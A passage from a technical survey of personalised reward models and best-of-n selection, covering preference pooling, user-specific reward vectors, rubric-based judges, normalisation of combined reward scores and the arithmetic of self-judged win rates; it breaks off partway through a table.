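A reward model trained on these comparisons would select C, although most users rank it third. Averaging the users' scores would select B, because the average weight on helpfulness is 0.53. If the annotators had never seen D, A would win 55% of its comparisons, B 50% and C 45%, so the model would select A. D can't win under any weights, but including it in the training data changes the model's choice from A to C. In a similar example by Shirali and colleagues, raising one response's share of the sampled alternatives from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two.

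Shirali and colleagues also show that pooling can favour a response that few people want. In their example, a third of users strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones and a third slightly prefer medium ones:

| Summary | Fans of long | Fans of short | Fans of medium | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

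The medium summary has the lowest average reward but the highest Borda count, because it wins 50.3% of its comparisons with each of the others. A real reward model could easily miss such a small margin, but with one that learned the order exactly, best-of-n would return the medium summary every time. The researchers found the same pattern in a Pew Research Center survey of 5,101 people about buying an electric car. "Not too likely" had the highest Borda count, though it was only the second or third choice of each political group. The average reward favoured "not at all likely". The researchers picked this question to illustrate the problem, so it isn't evidence of how often pooling goes wrong.

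One remedy, from Siththaranjan and colleagues, is to train a single reward model to output a distribution of scores for each response instead of one number. On data that mixed helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, this distribution revealed where the two goals conflicted. Penalising responses with uncertain scores then made the model much less likely to prefer answers to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safety training. A wide distribution shows that people disagree about a response, but choosing one for the current user still requires knowing which response that user would prefer.

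### User vectors learned from past choices

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) uses a weighted sum but learns both the qualities and the weights. The training data identifies which annotator made each comparison. From this data, the model learns a set of features that all users share and a vector of weights for each annotator. For a new user, the features stay fixed and only the weights are learned, which takes about 30 comparisons. The weights can be negative, so a response like D can now be chosen. For example, D would win with a weight of −1 on helpfulness and 0 on brevity.

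Barreto and colleagues created artificial users who liked or disliked each of 13 measurable properties of a response, such as its length or its number of adverbs. They trained on 60,829 comparisons and tested on 500 new users. For each test prompt, they took up to 40 responses from two Gemma models, then selected one response with the personalised reward model and one with a non-personalised reward model. The artificial user's own score decided which of the two was better. The personalised model's selection won more often, and its advantage grew with n. This may be because a larger pool contains more responses that suit one user unusually well, and only a selector that uses that user's preferences can find them.

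The test suits the method because the artificial users' preferences really were weighted sums. The model still had to discover useful features by itself, and fitting user weights to an ordinary reward model's features instead gave no improvement over that model. In a more realistic test, published reward models stood in for the users, with one held out each time. The personalised model matched or beat the alternatives in most cases, but only on examples where at least three of the eight or ten "users" disagreed with the majority.

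In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) infer the user vector with a second network, the encoder. The encoder takes a few of the user's past choices and outputs a probability distribution over possible vectors. The reward model then scores each response using a vector drawn from that distribution. One test used data from two artificial users, one who valued helpfulness and one who valued honesty, and included only pairs on which they disagreed. With Llama 2 7B, this method predicted 76% of choices correctly, compared with 47% for a pooled model. The pooled result is not very informative, because a model that can't distinguish two equally common users who always disagree will be right about half the time. With four users who sometimes agreed, and the smaller GPT-2, the gap was narrower, at 61% against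 53%.

Poddar and colleagues noticed that the learned rewards had vastly different scales for different users. Their example, in which scores of 100 and 50 fit a user's choice exactly as well as 50 and 0, shows only that the scores have no fixed zero point, because the gap is 50 both times. A more likely cause of the different scales is that some users choose more consistently than others. If a user always chooses the same way, larger gaps between scores always fit the data better, so training can keep stretching that user's scores.

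Their fix replaces each reward with the average probability that this user would prefer the response to others in the data, which always lies between 0 and 1. This is again a Borda count, but for one user instead of a whole population. The fix doesn't change which response best-of-n selects for a single user, because it preserves the order of the responses. It matters when someone adds up scores from several users, for example to select one answer for a group. With the original rewards, if one member's scores for two answers differ by 10 points and another's by 1, the first member effectively decides for both.

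### Rubrics and users' own texts

A rubric describes the user's preference in words, so a grader can use it without any past choices. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on 2,830 questions, each from a different user and paired with a rubric listing about five points the user wanted the answer to cover. Gemini 3 Flash wrote two answers to each question, one that followed the rubric and one that avoided it. A reward model is correct if it picks the first. Without the rubric, the most accurate model, Gemini 3 Flash itself, was correct on 72.4% to 75.9% of the questions, depending on the subject area. With the rubric, its accuracy rose to between 97.8% and 99.1%.

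Ma, Gao and colleagues conclude that reward models struggle with personalisation, but in the main test the models saw neither the rubric nor the user's history, so they could not know what the user wanted. Accuracy above 50% must come from other differences between the answers. The researchers acknowledge that almost anyone would want some of the things in the rubrics. The answers also differed somewhat in general quality. Human raters scored those that followed the rubric 4.89 to 4.97 out of 5 for helpfulness, and the others 4.30 to 4.55. Style may contribute too, since a simple classifier that saw only how often words like "the" and "of" occurred reached 61% to 65% accuracy, although it had the advantage of training on similar pairs. However, rewording all the answers changed the accuracy of six reward models by at most 2.1 percentage points, which is evidence against style as an explanation.

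Most of the reward models did worse when given the user's earlier questions as extra input. Ordinary reward models are trained on prompts and responses, so they handle a list of earlier questions poorly. It worked better to train a separate model to predict a rubric from these questions and give the reward model that rubric instead.

Ma, Gao and colleagues also tested whether results on the pairs predict best-of-n performance. Six reward models each selected from 16 answers by a small language model, and a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, scored the selected answers against the user's rubric. The average score was 0.14 without selection and between 0.18 and 0.23 with it. The rank correlation between accuracy on the pairs and these scores was 0.26, and the reward model with the lowest accuracy was the second-best selector. With six models, a correlation of 0.26 could easily be chance, although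 the researchers call their benchmark a faithful predictor.

In a later paper from the same group, Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, compared the selected responses with a text meant to show what the user wanted, such as the headline that the user had actually written for an article. They drew 64 responses per prompt from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with the user's profile in the prompt, and measured quality by ROUGE-L, a version of the word-overlap metric ROUGE. Perfect selection meant picking the response with the highest ROUGE-L. Four general reward models of seven or eight billion parameters also selected from these pools. The table shows the best recovery that any of them achieved on each dataset:

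| Task | Datasets | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Short texts in the user's style | News headlines, paper titles, tweets | 4%, 2%, 8% |
| Explanations of recommendations | Amazon, Yelp, Google | 23%, 6%, 11% |
| Long answers to questions | Arts, lifestyle, society | −5%, −5%, 0% |

General reward models captured at most 23% of the possible gain, even on the task that suited them best. On the long answers, using them to select from 64 responses was no better than taking one at random. Ma, Zhang and Zhao then trained a much smaller selector that reads the language model's internal representations of the prompt, the profile and the response. Its largest version, with 30 million parameters, captured 12% to 66% of the possible gain, depending on the dataset. An eight-billion-parameter reward model fine-tuned on the same data captured 22% to 70%.

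These results show that a selector trained for the task does much better than a general one, but not that it does better because it has information about the individual user. When the researchers gave each user's selector a different user's profile or fitted vector on the recommendation datasets, average ROUGE-L changed by at most 0.0008. The small selector's lead over the best general reward model on the Amazon data was 0.048, so almost all of that lead must come from something the users have in common, probably the typical style of texts in the dataset. The researchers attribute the small change to the responses already being personalised, because the language model was given the profile when it wrote them.

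The comparison also disadvantages the general reward models. They received the profile as part of the prompt, which made most reward models worse in the group's earlier paper. The small selector, meanwhile, learned to predict ROUGE-L, the metric used to score it. It also came first on all nine datasets under BLEU, but BLEU counts overlapping words too. Stiennon and colleagues found that people preferred summaries chosen by reward models to those chosen by ROUGE, so a general reward model could lose this comparison and still return answers that users prefer. For the long answers, the comparison texts were answers that Gemini 3 Flash had written for Personalized RewardBench, rather than texts written by the users.

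### Whose preference the judge applies

A judge also has preferences, and they affect the win rate as much as the user's do. Suppose a user puts a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, so that the selector returns A. The baseline is one of the other three responses, picked at random. The win rate then depends on how much weight the judge gives to helpfulness:

| Judge's weight on helpfulness | Responses that A beats | Win rate of A |
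|---|---|---|
| Above 0.60 | B, C and D | 100% |
| 0.54 to 0.60 | C and D | 67% |
| 0.47 to 0.54 | D | 33% |
| Below 0.47 | None | 0% |

A judge who shares the user's weights gives the personalised selector's response a win rate of 100% against the rest of the pool, while a judge who weights both qualities equally gives it 33%. The choice of judge can even reverse the ranking of two systems. A selector that ignores the user and weights both qualities equally would return B. The equal-weight judge would give B a win rate of 100% and so rank this selector above the personalised one. The user would rank the selectors the other way round, because they would prefer B to only two of the other three responses. An evaluation of personalised selection therefore needs a judge that applies the user's preferences.

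A rubric can give the judge this knowledge, but the selector may have used the same rubric, in which case the judge may not be independent. Sharing the rubric does no harm if it is accurate, because the selector and the judge should both aim at what the user wants, but an inaccurate rubric can bias the measured win rate. Suppose the user cares equally about helpfulness and brevity, but the rubric implies a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness. The selector returns A, and a judge that follows the rubric rates A above every other response, although the user prefers A only to D. The reported win rate is 100% when the true one is 33%, and further testing with this rubric would not reveal the difference.

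In the best-of-16 test by Ma, Gao and colleagues, the reward models weren't given the rubric, so this problem didn't arise. It would if the selector used the judge's rubric, and to a lesser degree if it used a predicted one, because the model that predicts rubrics was trained on rubrics of the same kind. In support of their judge, the researchers report that human raters favoured the same answer as it did in 97.5% of the pairs. But those raters also scored the answers against the rubric, and one answer in each pair had been written to avoid it. Their agreement therefore shows that the judge applies a rubric much as people do, but not that the rubric describes the user correctly.

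To find that out, someone has to ask the user, or compare the judge's verdicts with choices by the user that neither the selector nor the rubric's author has seen. Barreto and colleagues could do the equivalent because they had created their users and knew exactly what each one liked. With real people, each user would need to make some extra comparisons to be set aside for the evaluation.

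## How normalisation changes a weighted choice

Best-of-n with a single reward model depends only on the order of the scores in a pool. A strictly increasing transformation always keeps the higher of two scores higher, so it leaves the winner unchanged, even if each prompt uses a different transformation. Other transformations can change the winner. For example, capping all scores at 5 would turn an 8 and a 5 into a tie, which the tie rule would then decide.

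Normalisation rescales scores so that a selector can compare or add them. It does not change which response plain best-of-n picks using one score, but it can change the choice when the selector combines that score with another quantity that has its own scale.

### Where scale matters

The most common case is a weighted sum of scores for several qualities. If helpfulness scores run from 1 to 8 and brevity scores from 0 to 1, equal weights don't give the two qualities equal influence on the total.

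The same problem affects ensembles, which average several reward models for the same quality in the hope that their errors cancel. When two Bradley–Terry models have different units because their annotators differed in consistency, a plain average gives more influence to the model with the more consistent annotators. That may be sensible, but developers should choose it deliberately. Some developers take the lowest score in the ensemble instead, as a precaution, but that rule depends on the models' zero points as well as their units.

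The scale of the rewards also determines how much a penalty matters. A developer might subtract 0.01 points per word to discourage long answers. A hundred extra words would lower an answer's score by one point, which would almost always determine the choice if the rewards in a pool differ by half a point, but almost never if they differ by fifty. *One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different kind of penalty to train a model to follow preference weights. The penalty grows with the distance between the model's average rewards and the weights themselves, so a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness is also a target score of 0.8. If a reward model's scores ran from 1 to 8, they would exceed every such target, and the penalty would push the trained model towards less helpful responses.

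A threshold, such as "return the top response only if it scores above 3", needs a zero point and a unit that mean the same thing for every prompt, but ordinary comparisons don't provide such a zero point.

In the last case, the selector picks a response at random with probability proportional to e^(r/T), where r is the response's score and T is the temperature. This is a softer version of best-of-n that can limit overoptimisation. If four responses have helpfulness scores of 8, 5, 2 and 1 and the temperature is 1, the top response has a 95% chance of being selected. Dividing the scores by their standard deviation of 2.74 lowers this to 66%, although the ranking doesn't change.

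### Influence is weight times spread

Responses A to D, whose standardised scores for helpfulness and brevity gave the thresholds of 0.60 and 0.47, have these raw scores:

| Response | Helpfulness | Brevity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0.1 |
| B | 5 | 0.6 |
| C | 2 | 0.9 |
| D | 1 | 0.8 |
| Average | 4 | 0.6 |
| Standard deviation | 2.74 | 0.31 |

The standard deviation, a measure of how far scores typically lie from their average, serves here as the spread. To see how it enters a weighted sum, write m_k for the average of reward k in the pool and s_k for its standard deviation. Every score is then

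r_k(yᵢ) = m_k + s_k · z_k(yᵢ),

where z_k(yᵢ) is the standardised score, which has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Putting this into the weighted sum gives

Σ w_k · r_k(yᵢ) = Σ w_k · m_k + Σ (w_k · s_k) · z_k(yᵢ).

The first term on the right is the same for every response, so it can't affect which one wins. The second term multiplies each standardised score by w_k · s_k. A reward's influence on an unnormalised sum is therefore its weight times its spread in the pool. *Swiss-Knife* (Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues, 2026) states this as a theorem and uses it to argue for normalising scores before adding them.

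With equal weights, helpfulness has an influence of 0.5 × 2.74 = 1.37 and brevity 0.5 × 0.31 = 0.15, so helpfulness has about 90% of the total. The raw sum selects A. It goes on selecting A for most other weights, because A beats B when

8w + 0.1(1 − w) > 5w + 0.6(1 − w), which means w > 1/7,

and above 1/7 it beats C and D as well. A user who puts a weight of 0.2 on helpfulness and 0.8 on brevity still gets the longest response in the pool. B wins only between 1/11 and 1/7, and C below 1/11.

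These are the same three winners, in the same order, as with the standardised scores. Raw weights of 1/7 and 1/11 give helpfulness 60% and 47% of the influence, the same two thresholds as before. Within one pool, then, standardising only changes the weights needed to select each response. Karmakar and colleagues make the general point that if some set of weights selects a response from the standardised scores, another set selects it from the raw ones.

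A developer still can't solve the problem by telling users to put very small weights on helpfulness, because the right correction differs between pools. Suppose the candidates for another prompt are about equally helpful, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and brevity varies as before. A raw weight of 1/7 would then give helpfulness 14% of the influence instead of 60%.

Influence in this sense is a coefficient, not the share of decisions a reward determines. If two rewards rank the responses identically, every set of weights selects the same response and the spreads are irrelevant. The spreads matter more when the rewards conflict, which they can do often. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) had a harmlessness model and a helpfulness model score the same responses to prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset of mostly harmful questions. The two models agreed on the order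 of only 26% of the pairs. For most of the other pairs, the weighted sum follows the reward whose weighted scores for the two responses are further apart. On summaries, a quality model and a faithfulness model agreed on 44% of pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance.

### Four ways to add the same scores

There are three common ways to put the scores in a pool on one scale. The z-score subtracts the pool's average and divides by its standard deviation. Min–max scaling subtracts the lowest score and divides by the range, so that the worst response gets 0 and the best gets 1. Ranking replaces each score by its position, here from 1 for the lowest to 4 for the highest. With equal weights on helpfulness and brevity, the weighted scores come out as follows:

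| Scores used | A | B | C | D | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | **4.05** | 2.80 | 1.45 | 0.90 | A |
| z-scores | −0.08 | **0.18** | 0.12 | −0.22 | B |
| Min–max | 0.50 | **0.60** | 0.57 | 0.44 | B |
| Ranks | 2.5 | 2.5 | **3.0** | 2.0 | C |

The user's weights and the reward models' raw scores are the same in all four rows, but three different responses win. Ranks favour C because they ignore the size of the gaps between scores. B's three-point lead over C in helpfulness counts as one place, while C's lead of 0.3 over B in brevity counts as two because D lies between them.

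Using ranks also changes which responses a user can get by adjusting the weights. The weighted sum of ranks selects A when the weight on helpfulness is above 0.6 and C when it is below, so no weight selects B. B lies above the straight line from A to C in the raw and standardised scores, but below it in the ranks. Z-scores preserve the set of selectable responses because they only shift and stretch each axis, which keeps straight lines straight. In their proof sketch, Karmakar and colleagues instead attribute this to z-scores increasing with each raw score, but that can't be the reason, since ranks do too.

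The choice between these rules depends on whether the gaps between scores carry information. If a helpfulness model orders responses reliably but the gaps between its scores are arbitrary, as may well be true of a language model's grades from 0 to 100, using ranks loses little. If the scores come from a well-fitted Bradley–Terry model, a lead of three points means that about 95% of annotators would prefer the higher-scoring response on that quality, and a lead of 0.3 means about 57% would. Ranks discard that difference, and z-scores discard much of it.

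### Losing responses that change the winner

Now suppose the language model produces a fifth response, E, with a helpfulness of −10 and a brevity of 0.5. It is worse than B, C and D on both qualities, and no sensible rule would return it. The raw sum still selects A and the rank sum still selects C. But z-scores and min–max both switch from B to C:

| Scores used | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
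| z-scores | −0.31 | 0.35 | **0.64** | 0.38 | −1.06 |
| Min–max | 0.50 | 0.73 | **0.83** | 0.74 | 0.25 |

Adding E raises the standard deviation of helpfulness from 2.74 to 6.11, so B's three-point lead over C shrinks from 1.10 standard deviations to 0.49. The standard deviation of brevity hardly changes, because E's brevity is close to the average, and C's lead there goes from 0.97 standard deviations to 1.08. Adding the bad response in effect moves weight from helpfulness to brevity. Two users with the same weights and the same four good candidates would get different answers if only one of them also drew a bad fifth response.

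In a larger pool, a single outlier has less effect on the standard deviation. If the pool held sixteen copies each of A to D, adding E would raise the standard deviation of helpfulness to only 3.22, which is still just enough to change the choice from B to C. A larger pool doesn't help min–max, because it depends only on the two most extreme responses, and the range would still grow from 7 to 18. Large pools also contain more extreme responses.

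Ranks resist outliers, because a terrible response can only take last place, but they still depend on where the other responses fall. If we add two responses to the original four, one with scores of 3 and 0.3 and another with 4 and 0.2, B beats both on both qualities. But both fall between B and C in helpfulness, so B is now three places ahead of C instead of one, while C remains two places ahead in brevity. The rank sum switches from C to B. An unweighted rank sum is the Borda count again, with reward models as the voters, and it depends on the list of alternatives in the same way.

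### Pools that hardly vary

The candidates for a prompt may be nearly identical in one quality. Suppose A to D keep their helpfulness scores but have brevity scores of 0.60, 0.61, 0.60 and 0.59. A sensible user would ignore differences of 0.01 and take A for its helpfulness. With equal weights, z-scores select B:

A: (1.46 + 0) / 2 = 0.73, B: (0.37 + 1.41) / 2 = 0.89.

Min–max and ranks also select B. All three methods rescale brevity until its spread matches that of helpfulness, so a lead of 0.01 in brevity outweighs a lead of three points in helpfulness. Differences this small can be pure noise, such as the effect of batch size on some reward models' scores, and normalisation would enlarge that noise to the scale of the differences in helpfulness.

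The usual protection is to add a small constant ε to the standard deviation before dividing, as Karmakar and colleagues do:

z = (r − m) / (s + ε).

An ε that only prevents division by zero doesn't help here. With ε = 0.1, B's advantage in brevity falls from 1.41 to 0.09, and A wins again. But ε is in the same units as the reward it adjusts, so one value can't suit every reward. In Karmakar and colleagues' system, the typical spreads of the three rewards are between 0.0008 and 0.0050. Adding 0.1 to each would make the divisors nearly equal and restore almost all of the imbalance that normalisation was meant to remove. Each reward needs its own ε, about as large as that reward's noise, which a developer could estimate by scoring the same responses several times.

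Another option is to divide each reward by a typical spread, such as the median of its standard deviations across many pools. Small differences in brevity would then stay small in a pool where brevity varies unusually little, and a single bad response like E couldn't change the scale. However, each reward's influence would match its weight only on average over prompts. That seems to fit what most users mean by a weight, since someone who cares equally about helpfulness and brevity presumably wants helpfulness to count for more when the candidates differ more in helpfulness.

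Normalisation also can't create differences that the responses don't have. Lee and colleagues reproduced MO-ODPO, a training method that draws two responses, labels the one with the higher weighted sum of rewards as preferred (a best-of-2 choice), and trains on that label. They point out that the reward that varies most decides the label unless the rewards share a scale, so the method rescales each reward to run from about 0 to 1. Even with this rescaling, the model they trained from Llama 2 7B gave much the same responses whatever weights the prompt asked for. They suspect that the starting model's responses differed too little in the two rewarded qualities for the weights to change many labels. MO-ODPO's developers, who trained a larger model for longer, did get different behaviour for different weights.

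### Scales that don't depend on the pool

A developer can also fix the scale in advance, so a response's rescaled score doesn't depend on which other candidates the model drew.

The simplest way to normalise is dataset-wide scaling, which subtracts one average and divides by one standard deviation, both computed over many prompts. Bad responses like E then can't affect the others' scores, and small differences stay small. However, the standard deviation over a dataset can mostly reflect differences between prompts, which don't affect the choice within a pool. In Landesberg's main test, only 26% of the variance in GPT-5's grades lay within prompts, so the typical spread within a pool was √0.26, or about half the overall standard deviation. Suppose a second reward has 90% of its variance within prompts. After dataset-wide scaling, both rewards have an overall standard deviation of 1, but their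 spreads within a pool are about 0.51 and 0.95. With equal weights, GPT-5's grades have only 35% of the influence.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, start from what a user with several goals might want, namely a response that is good in every respect. They call a response good on a quality if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of this is sigmoid(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the reference's score. If the judgements on different qualities are independent for a given response, the probability that it is good on all of them is the product of these probabilities. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

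u = Σ log sigmoid(r_k − r_k,ref).

Adding scores transformed in this way amounts to a logical AND. In an example from the paper, one response beats the reference with probability 0.90 on each of two qualities, and another with probabilities 0.45 and 0.99. The raw Bradley–Terry scores relative to the reference are 2.2 on both qualities for the first response and −0.2 and 4.6 for the second, so the two responses tie at 4.4. The products of the probabilities are 0.81 and 0.45, so the transformed sum selects the first response. A very high score on one quality no longer makes up for a poor one on another, because the log-sigmoid flattens out above the reference. Going from a 99% to a 99.9% chance of beating the reference adds 2.3 points to the raw score but only 0.009 to the transformed one.

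Subtracting the reference's score removes the arbitrary constant that a Bradley–Terry model can add for each prompt, but it keeps the score's unit. In the raw pool, with B as the reference on both qualities, the products are 0.36 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.03 for C, so A wins, as it did with the raw sum. This result is reasonable if both scores come from Bradley–Terry models, because annotators would prefer A to B on helpfulness 95% of the time, and B to A on brevity only 62% of the time. If the brevity score is just a formula written to run from 0 to 1, the 62% is meaningless, and so is the product. The case for normalising a reward is therefore strongest when its unit is arbitrary, and weaker when the unit comes from people's choices.

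The independence assumption is also debatable, because an annotator who finds an answer rude may mark it down on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The reference determines how strict the AND is. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they used the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores, estimated from 64 samples per prompt. When they trained a model to be both helpful and harmless, transformed sums did better than raw ones at every strength of training they tried. These experiments used reinforcement learning, where the size of a reward matters as well as its rank. In best-of-n with a single reward, the log-sigmoid does not change which response is selected, because it is strictly increasing.

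Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, replace the score by the share of the model's own responses that it beats, counting ties as half:

c(x, y) = P(r(x, z) < r(x, y)) + ½ · P(r(x, z) = r(x, y)), where z is a fresh response from the model.

They call this the calibrated reward. Any strictly increasing transformation of r leaves it unchanged, so the zero point and unit of r don't matter. If ties are rare, the calibrated rewards of the model's own responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every prompt and every reward model. Every reward then has the same expected spread in a weighted sum, and its influence matches its weight. Balashankar and colleagues plotted the scores of 100 responses to each of ten prompts against their ranks. The shape of the curve differed from prompt to prompt, and a single rescaling for the whole dataset couldn't correct this.

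The calibrated reward is a rank computed against a separate sample, so it avoids the problem with E but keeps two weaknesses of ranks. It ignores the size of gaps, and it spreads a quality evenly over the whole scale even if the responses barely differ in it. It also has to be estimated from a finite number K of samples. Balashankar and colleagues give a bound on the error, √(ln(2/δ) / 2K), which holds for all responses at once with probability 1 − δ. For the K = 100 that they used and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.14. Reducing it to 0.05 takes about 740 samples. They could draw the samples once for each training prompt and reuse them. Selecting a response to a new prompt would require new samples, and a user who can generate another hundred responses might prefer to add them to the candidate pool. Their experiments used one reward at a time, again in training, so they did not test how well calibrated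 rewards work in a weighted sum.

None of these methods reveals whether the best response in the pool is any good. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, address this by changing the data. Their annotators see one or more responses and can reject them all. The model assumes that an annotator chooses response i with probability

P(i) = e^(rᵢ) / (1 + Σ e^(rⱼ)),

where the 1 stands for rejecting everything, an option whose score is fixed at 0. A response with a score of 0, shown alone, has a 50% chance of acceptance, and one with a score of 1 has a 73% chance. A positive score therefore means that the response is more likely acceptable than not, for that prompt and those annotators. Anchoring the scores in this way shifts all responses to a prompt by the same amount, so the best-of-n winner stays the same. What the selector gains is a meaningful threshold. It can draw small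 batches and stop at the first acceptable response, or return nothing when every candidate scores below zero. In a test on film reviews, Rho and Lee report 70% fewer unacceptable responses than with ordinary best-of-n when they set the method up for reliability, and a 22% gain in speed when they set it up to stop early.

Setting each quality's zero at the threshold of acceptability would also repair the rule of selecting the response whose lowest score is highest, which otherwise depends on arbitrary zero points. But resampling the dataset can easily shift this zero. Suppose annotators reject everything in 20% of cases, and a developer balances the dataset by resampling until these cases make up half. Rho and Lee's formula gives a bias of ln(0.5/0.8) − ln(0.5/0.2) = −1.39. A response with a true score of 1 would then score −0.39, and the selector would discard it.

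The methods compare as follows, with M and S for the average and standard deviation over a whole dataset:

| Method | Rescaled score | Can a losing response change the winner? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool z-score | (r − m) / s | Yes | Magnifies noise when the pool hardly varies |
| Min–max | (r − min) / (max − min) | Yes | Depends on the two most extreme responses |
| Ranks | Position in the pool | Yes | Ignores the size of gaps |
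| Dataset-wide scaling | (r − M) / S | No | S mostly measures differences between prompts |
| Log-sigmoid | log sigmoid(r − r_ref) | No | Keeps the unit and needs a reference |
| Calibrated reward | Share of the model's own samples beaten | No | Needs many extra samples |
| Acceptability zero | r minus the score of rejecting all | No | Needs new annotations and keeps the unit |

### What happens when a real system stops normalising

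Karmakar and colleagues tested normalisation in Swiss-Knife, a system that builds text step by step. At each step, a small language model proposes seven continuations and the system adds one to the text. Add-ons to a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, give each continuation reward scores for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Each score is an average log-ratio per token, as in DPO. The system converts the three scores to z-scores within the seven continuations and adds them using the user's weights. It then compares the continuations in a pairwise tournament, which also takes into account how probable each one is under the small model. The system draws one at random, with better odds for continuations that have a high tournament rating and a high weighted score.

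The spread of the raw scores differed widely between criteria. The median standard deviation among the seven candidates was 0.0050 for harmlessness, 0.0035 for helpfulness and 0.0008 for honesty, a ratio that the paper gives as 6.4 : 4.5 : 1.0. If each criterion's influence is proportional to its weight times its spread, equal weights would leave honesty with about 9% of the influence instead of a third.

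To see what normalisation contributes, the researchers switched it off and repeated their test on 60 prompts with seven sets of weights. A larger Qwen model judged the responses, and the composite score is a harmonic mean of quality, safety and honesty, which is low if any of the three is low:

| Measure | With normalisation | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Composite | 0.741 | 0.524 |
| Quality | 0.792 | 0.596 |
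| Honesty | 0.660 | 0.414 |
| Safety | 0.963 | 0.971 |

The drop of 0.217 in the composite is large (95% confidence interval 0.187 to 0.246). Karmakar and colleagues attribute it to the unequal spreads, and note that honesty, the reward with the smallest spread, fell most while safety was unaffected. They acknowledge that the test removed normalisation everywhere at once, including between the tournament ratings and the rewards.

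The paper's results by weight suggest that the unequal spreads explain little of the drop. Three of the seven settings put all the weight on a single reward, where differences in spread between rewards can't matter. The composite fell there too, for instance from 0.780 to 0.573 with all the weight on honesty. On average it fell by about 0.20 in these three settings and by about 0.22 in the four that mixed rewards. (These figures are higher than the paired ones in the table because they come from the averages for each setting. The normalised figures cover all 120 prompts.) The unnormalised system also scored much lower on honesty than Qwen2.5-7B did with no selection at all (0.651), and losing the influence of one reward shouldn't push it below that baseline. We can learn little from safety either way, because nearly every system in the study scored above 0.96.

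A better explanation is that, without normalisation, the tournament term dominated the final draw. The paper reports that it was typically 524 times as large as the reward term, compared with about the same size when both were on a common scale, so the weighted score had almost no direct effect on the final choice. Influence is still weight times spread, but here the imbalance was between the rewards and the rest of the selector. The experiment supports normalising whatever a selector adds together, but it doesn't show how much is lost when three rewards with spreads of 6.4 : 4.5 : 1.0 go into a plain weighted sum. To measure that, the researchers would need to remove only the normalisation between the rewards.

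The evidence that normalised weights give users what they ask for is also weak. Across the weight settings, the correlation between the weight on a quality and the system's score on it was 0.21, which is not statistically significant. Putting all the weight on honesty gave an honesty score of 0.649, lower than the 0.694 that two mixed settings reached. The composite score varied by 0.028 across settings, about as much as for the unmodified model, which doesn't use the weights. The test covered only seven settings, and the judge belongs to the same model family as the system it judged. The system also picks among continuations and draws its choice at random, so the size of the effect may differ in best-of-n on whole responses.

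Lee and colleagues' training study, however, seems at first to suggest that the choice of normalisation matters little. They trained a single model to follow weights stated in the prompt, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", while a second procedure, the adversary, kept shifting the training towards the weights on which the model currently performed worst. To compare rewards on different scales, the adversary used a smoothed rank within a batch of eight responses. When the researchers replaced this with min–max scaling over each reward's known range, the resulting models had nearly the same trade-offs between harmlessness and helpfulness, and between humour and helpfulness, averaged over five training runs.

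The two findings are compatible. Karmakar and colleagues compared normalised scores with raw ones, while Lee and colleagues compared two kinds of normalised score. Only the adversary used the rescaled rewards, and the model learned from the raw weighted sum. The adversary also averages over many responses before it shifts the weights, so judging one response differently has little effect on them. A best-of-n selector makes one choice per pool, without such averaging, and on the pool of A to D, min–max and ranks return different responses to the same user.

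## The win rate that selection produces by arithmetic

Weights and normalisation decide which response a selector returns, but they usually don't affect its win rate when the selector is also the judge. Suppose a language model produces n responses for the pool and one more as the baseline. All n + 1 come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to have the highest score. The baseline has it with probability 1/(n + 1). Otherwise the highest score belongs to a response in the pool, which best-of-n returns and which then beats the baseline. Without ties, therefore,

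win rate = n / (n + 1).

The win rate is 80% for n = 4, 94% for n = 16 and 98% for n = 64. The argument requires only that a response's score doesn't depend on the other responses in the pool, which rules out pool z-scores but not a fixed weighted sum. It applies whatever the score measures. Picking the most helpful of four candidates and picking the rudest both give an 80% win rate, as long as the same score is used to pick the response and to judge it. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) derive the same formula for continuous scores in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* and point out that it holds for any set of prompts.

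Even a selector that picks among four responses by scoring them at random gets an 80% win rate if the evaluation reuses those scores and scores the baseline at random too. If the evaluation draws new random scores for the comparison, the win rate falls to 50%, which is correct for a selector whose scores are unrelated to quality.

When the same reward model selects and judges the responses, the win rate is useful only as a check on the software. A win rate far from n/(n + 1) suggests ties, a baseline sampled with different settings, or a bug.

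The same reasoning covers two systems that use the same selector with different pool sizes. If one draws n responses and the other draws m, the highest of the n + m scores belongs to the first system's pool with probability

n / (n + m).

Best-of-16 therefore beats best-of-4 80% of the time, as often as best-of-4 beats a single response. Doubling the pool always gives a 67% win rate over the smaller pool, even from 512 to 1,024 responses. The expression also equals sigmoid(log n − log m), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with a score of log n for best-of-n. A ranking of systems built from such comparisons would look perfectly consistent but reflect only the pool sizes.

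### Reusing the pool as the baseline

To avoid generating an extra response, a developer might take the baseline from the pool itself, for instance by using the first response the model produced. With independent draws, position has nothing to do with the score, so this amounts to a random pick. With probability 1/n, the pick is the winner, which then has to compete against itself. The reported win rate depends on how the evaluation treats these self-matches:

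| Baseline | Formula | n = 4 | n = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh response | n / (n + 1) | 80% | 94.1% |
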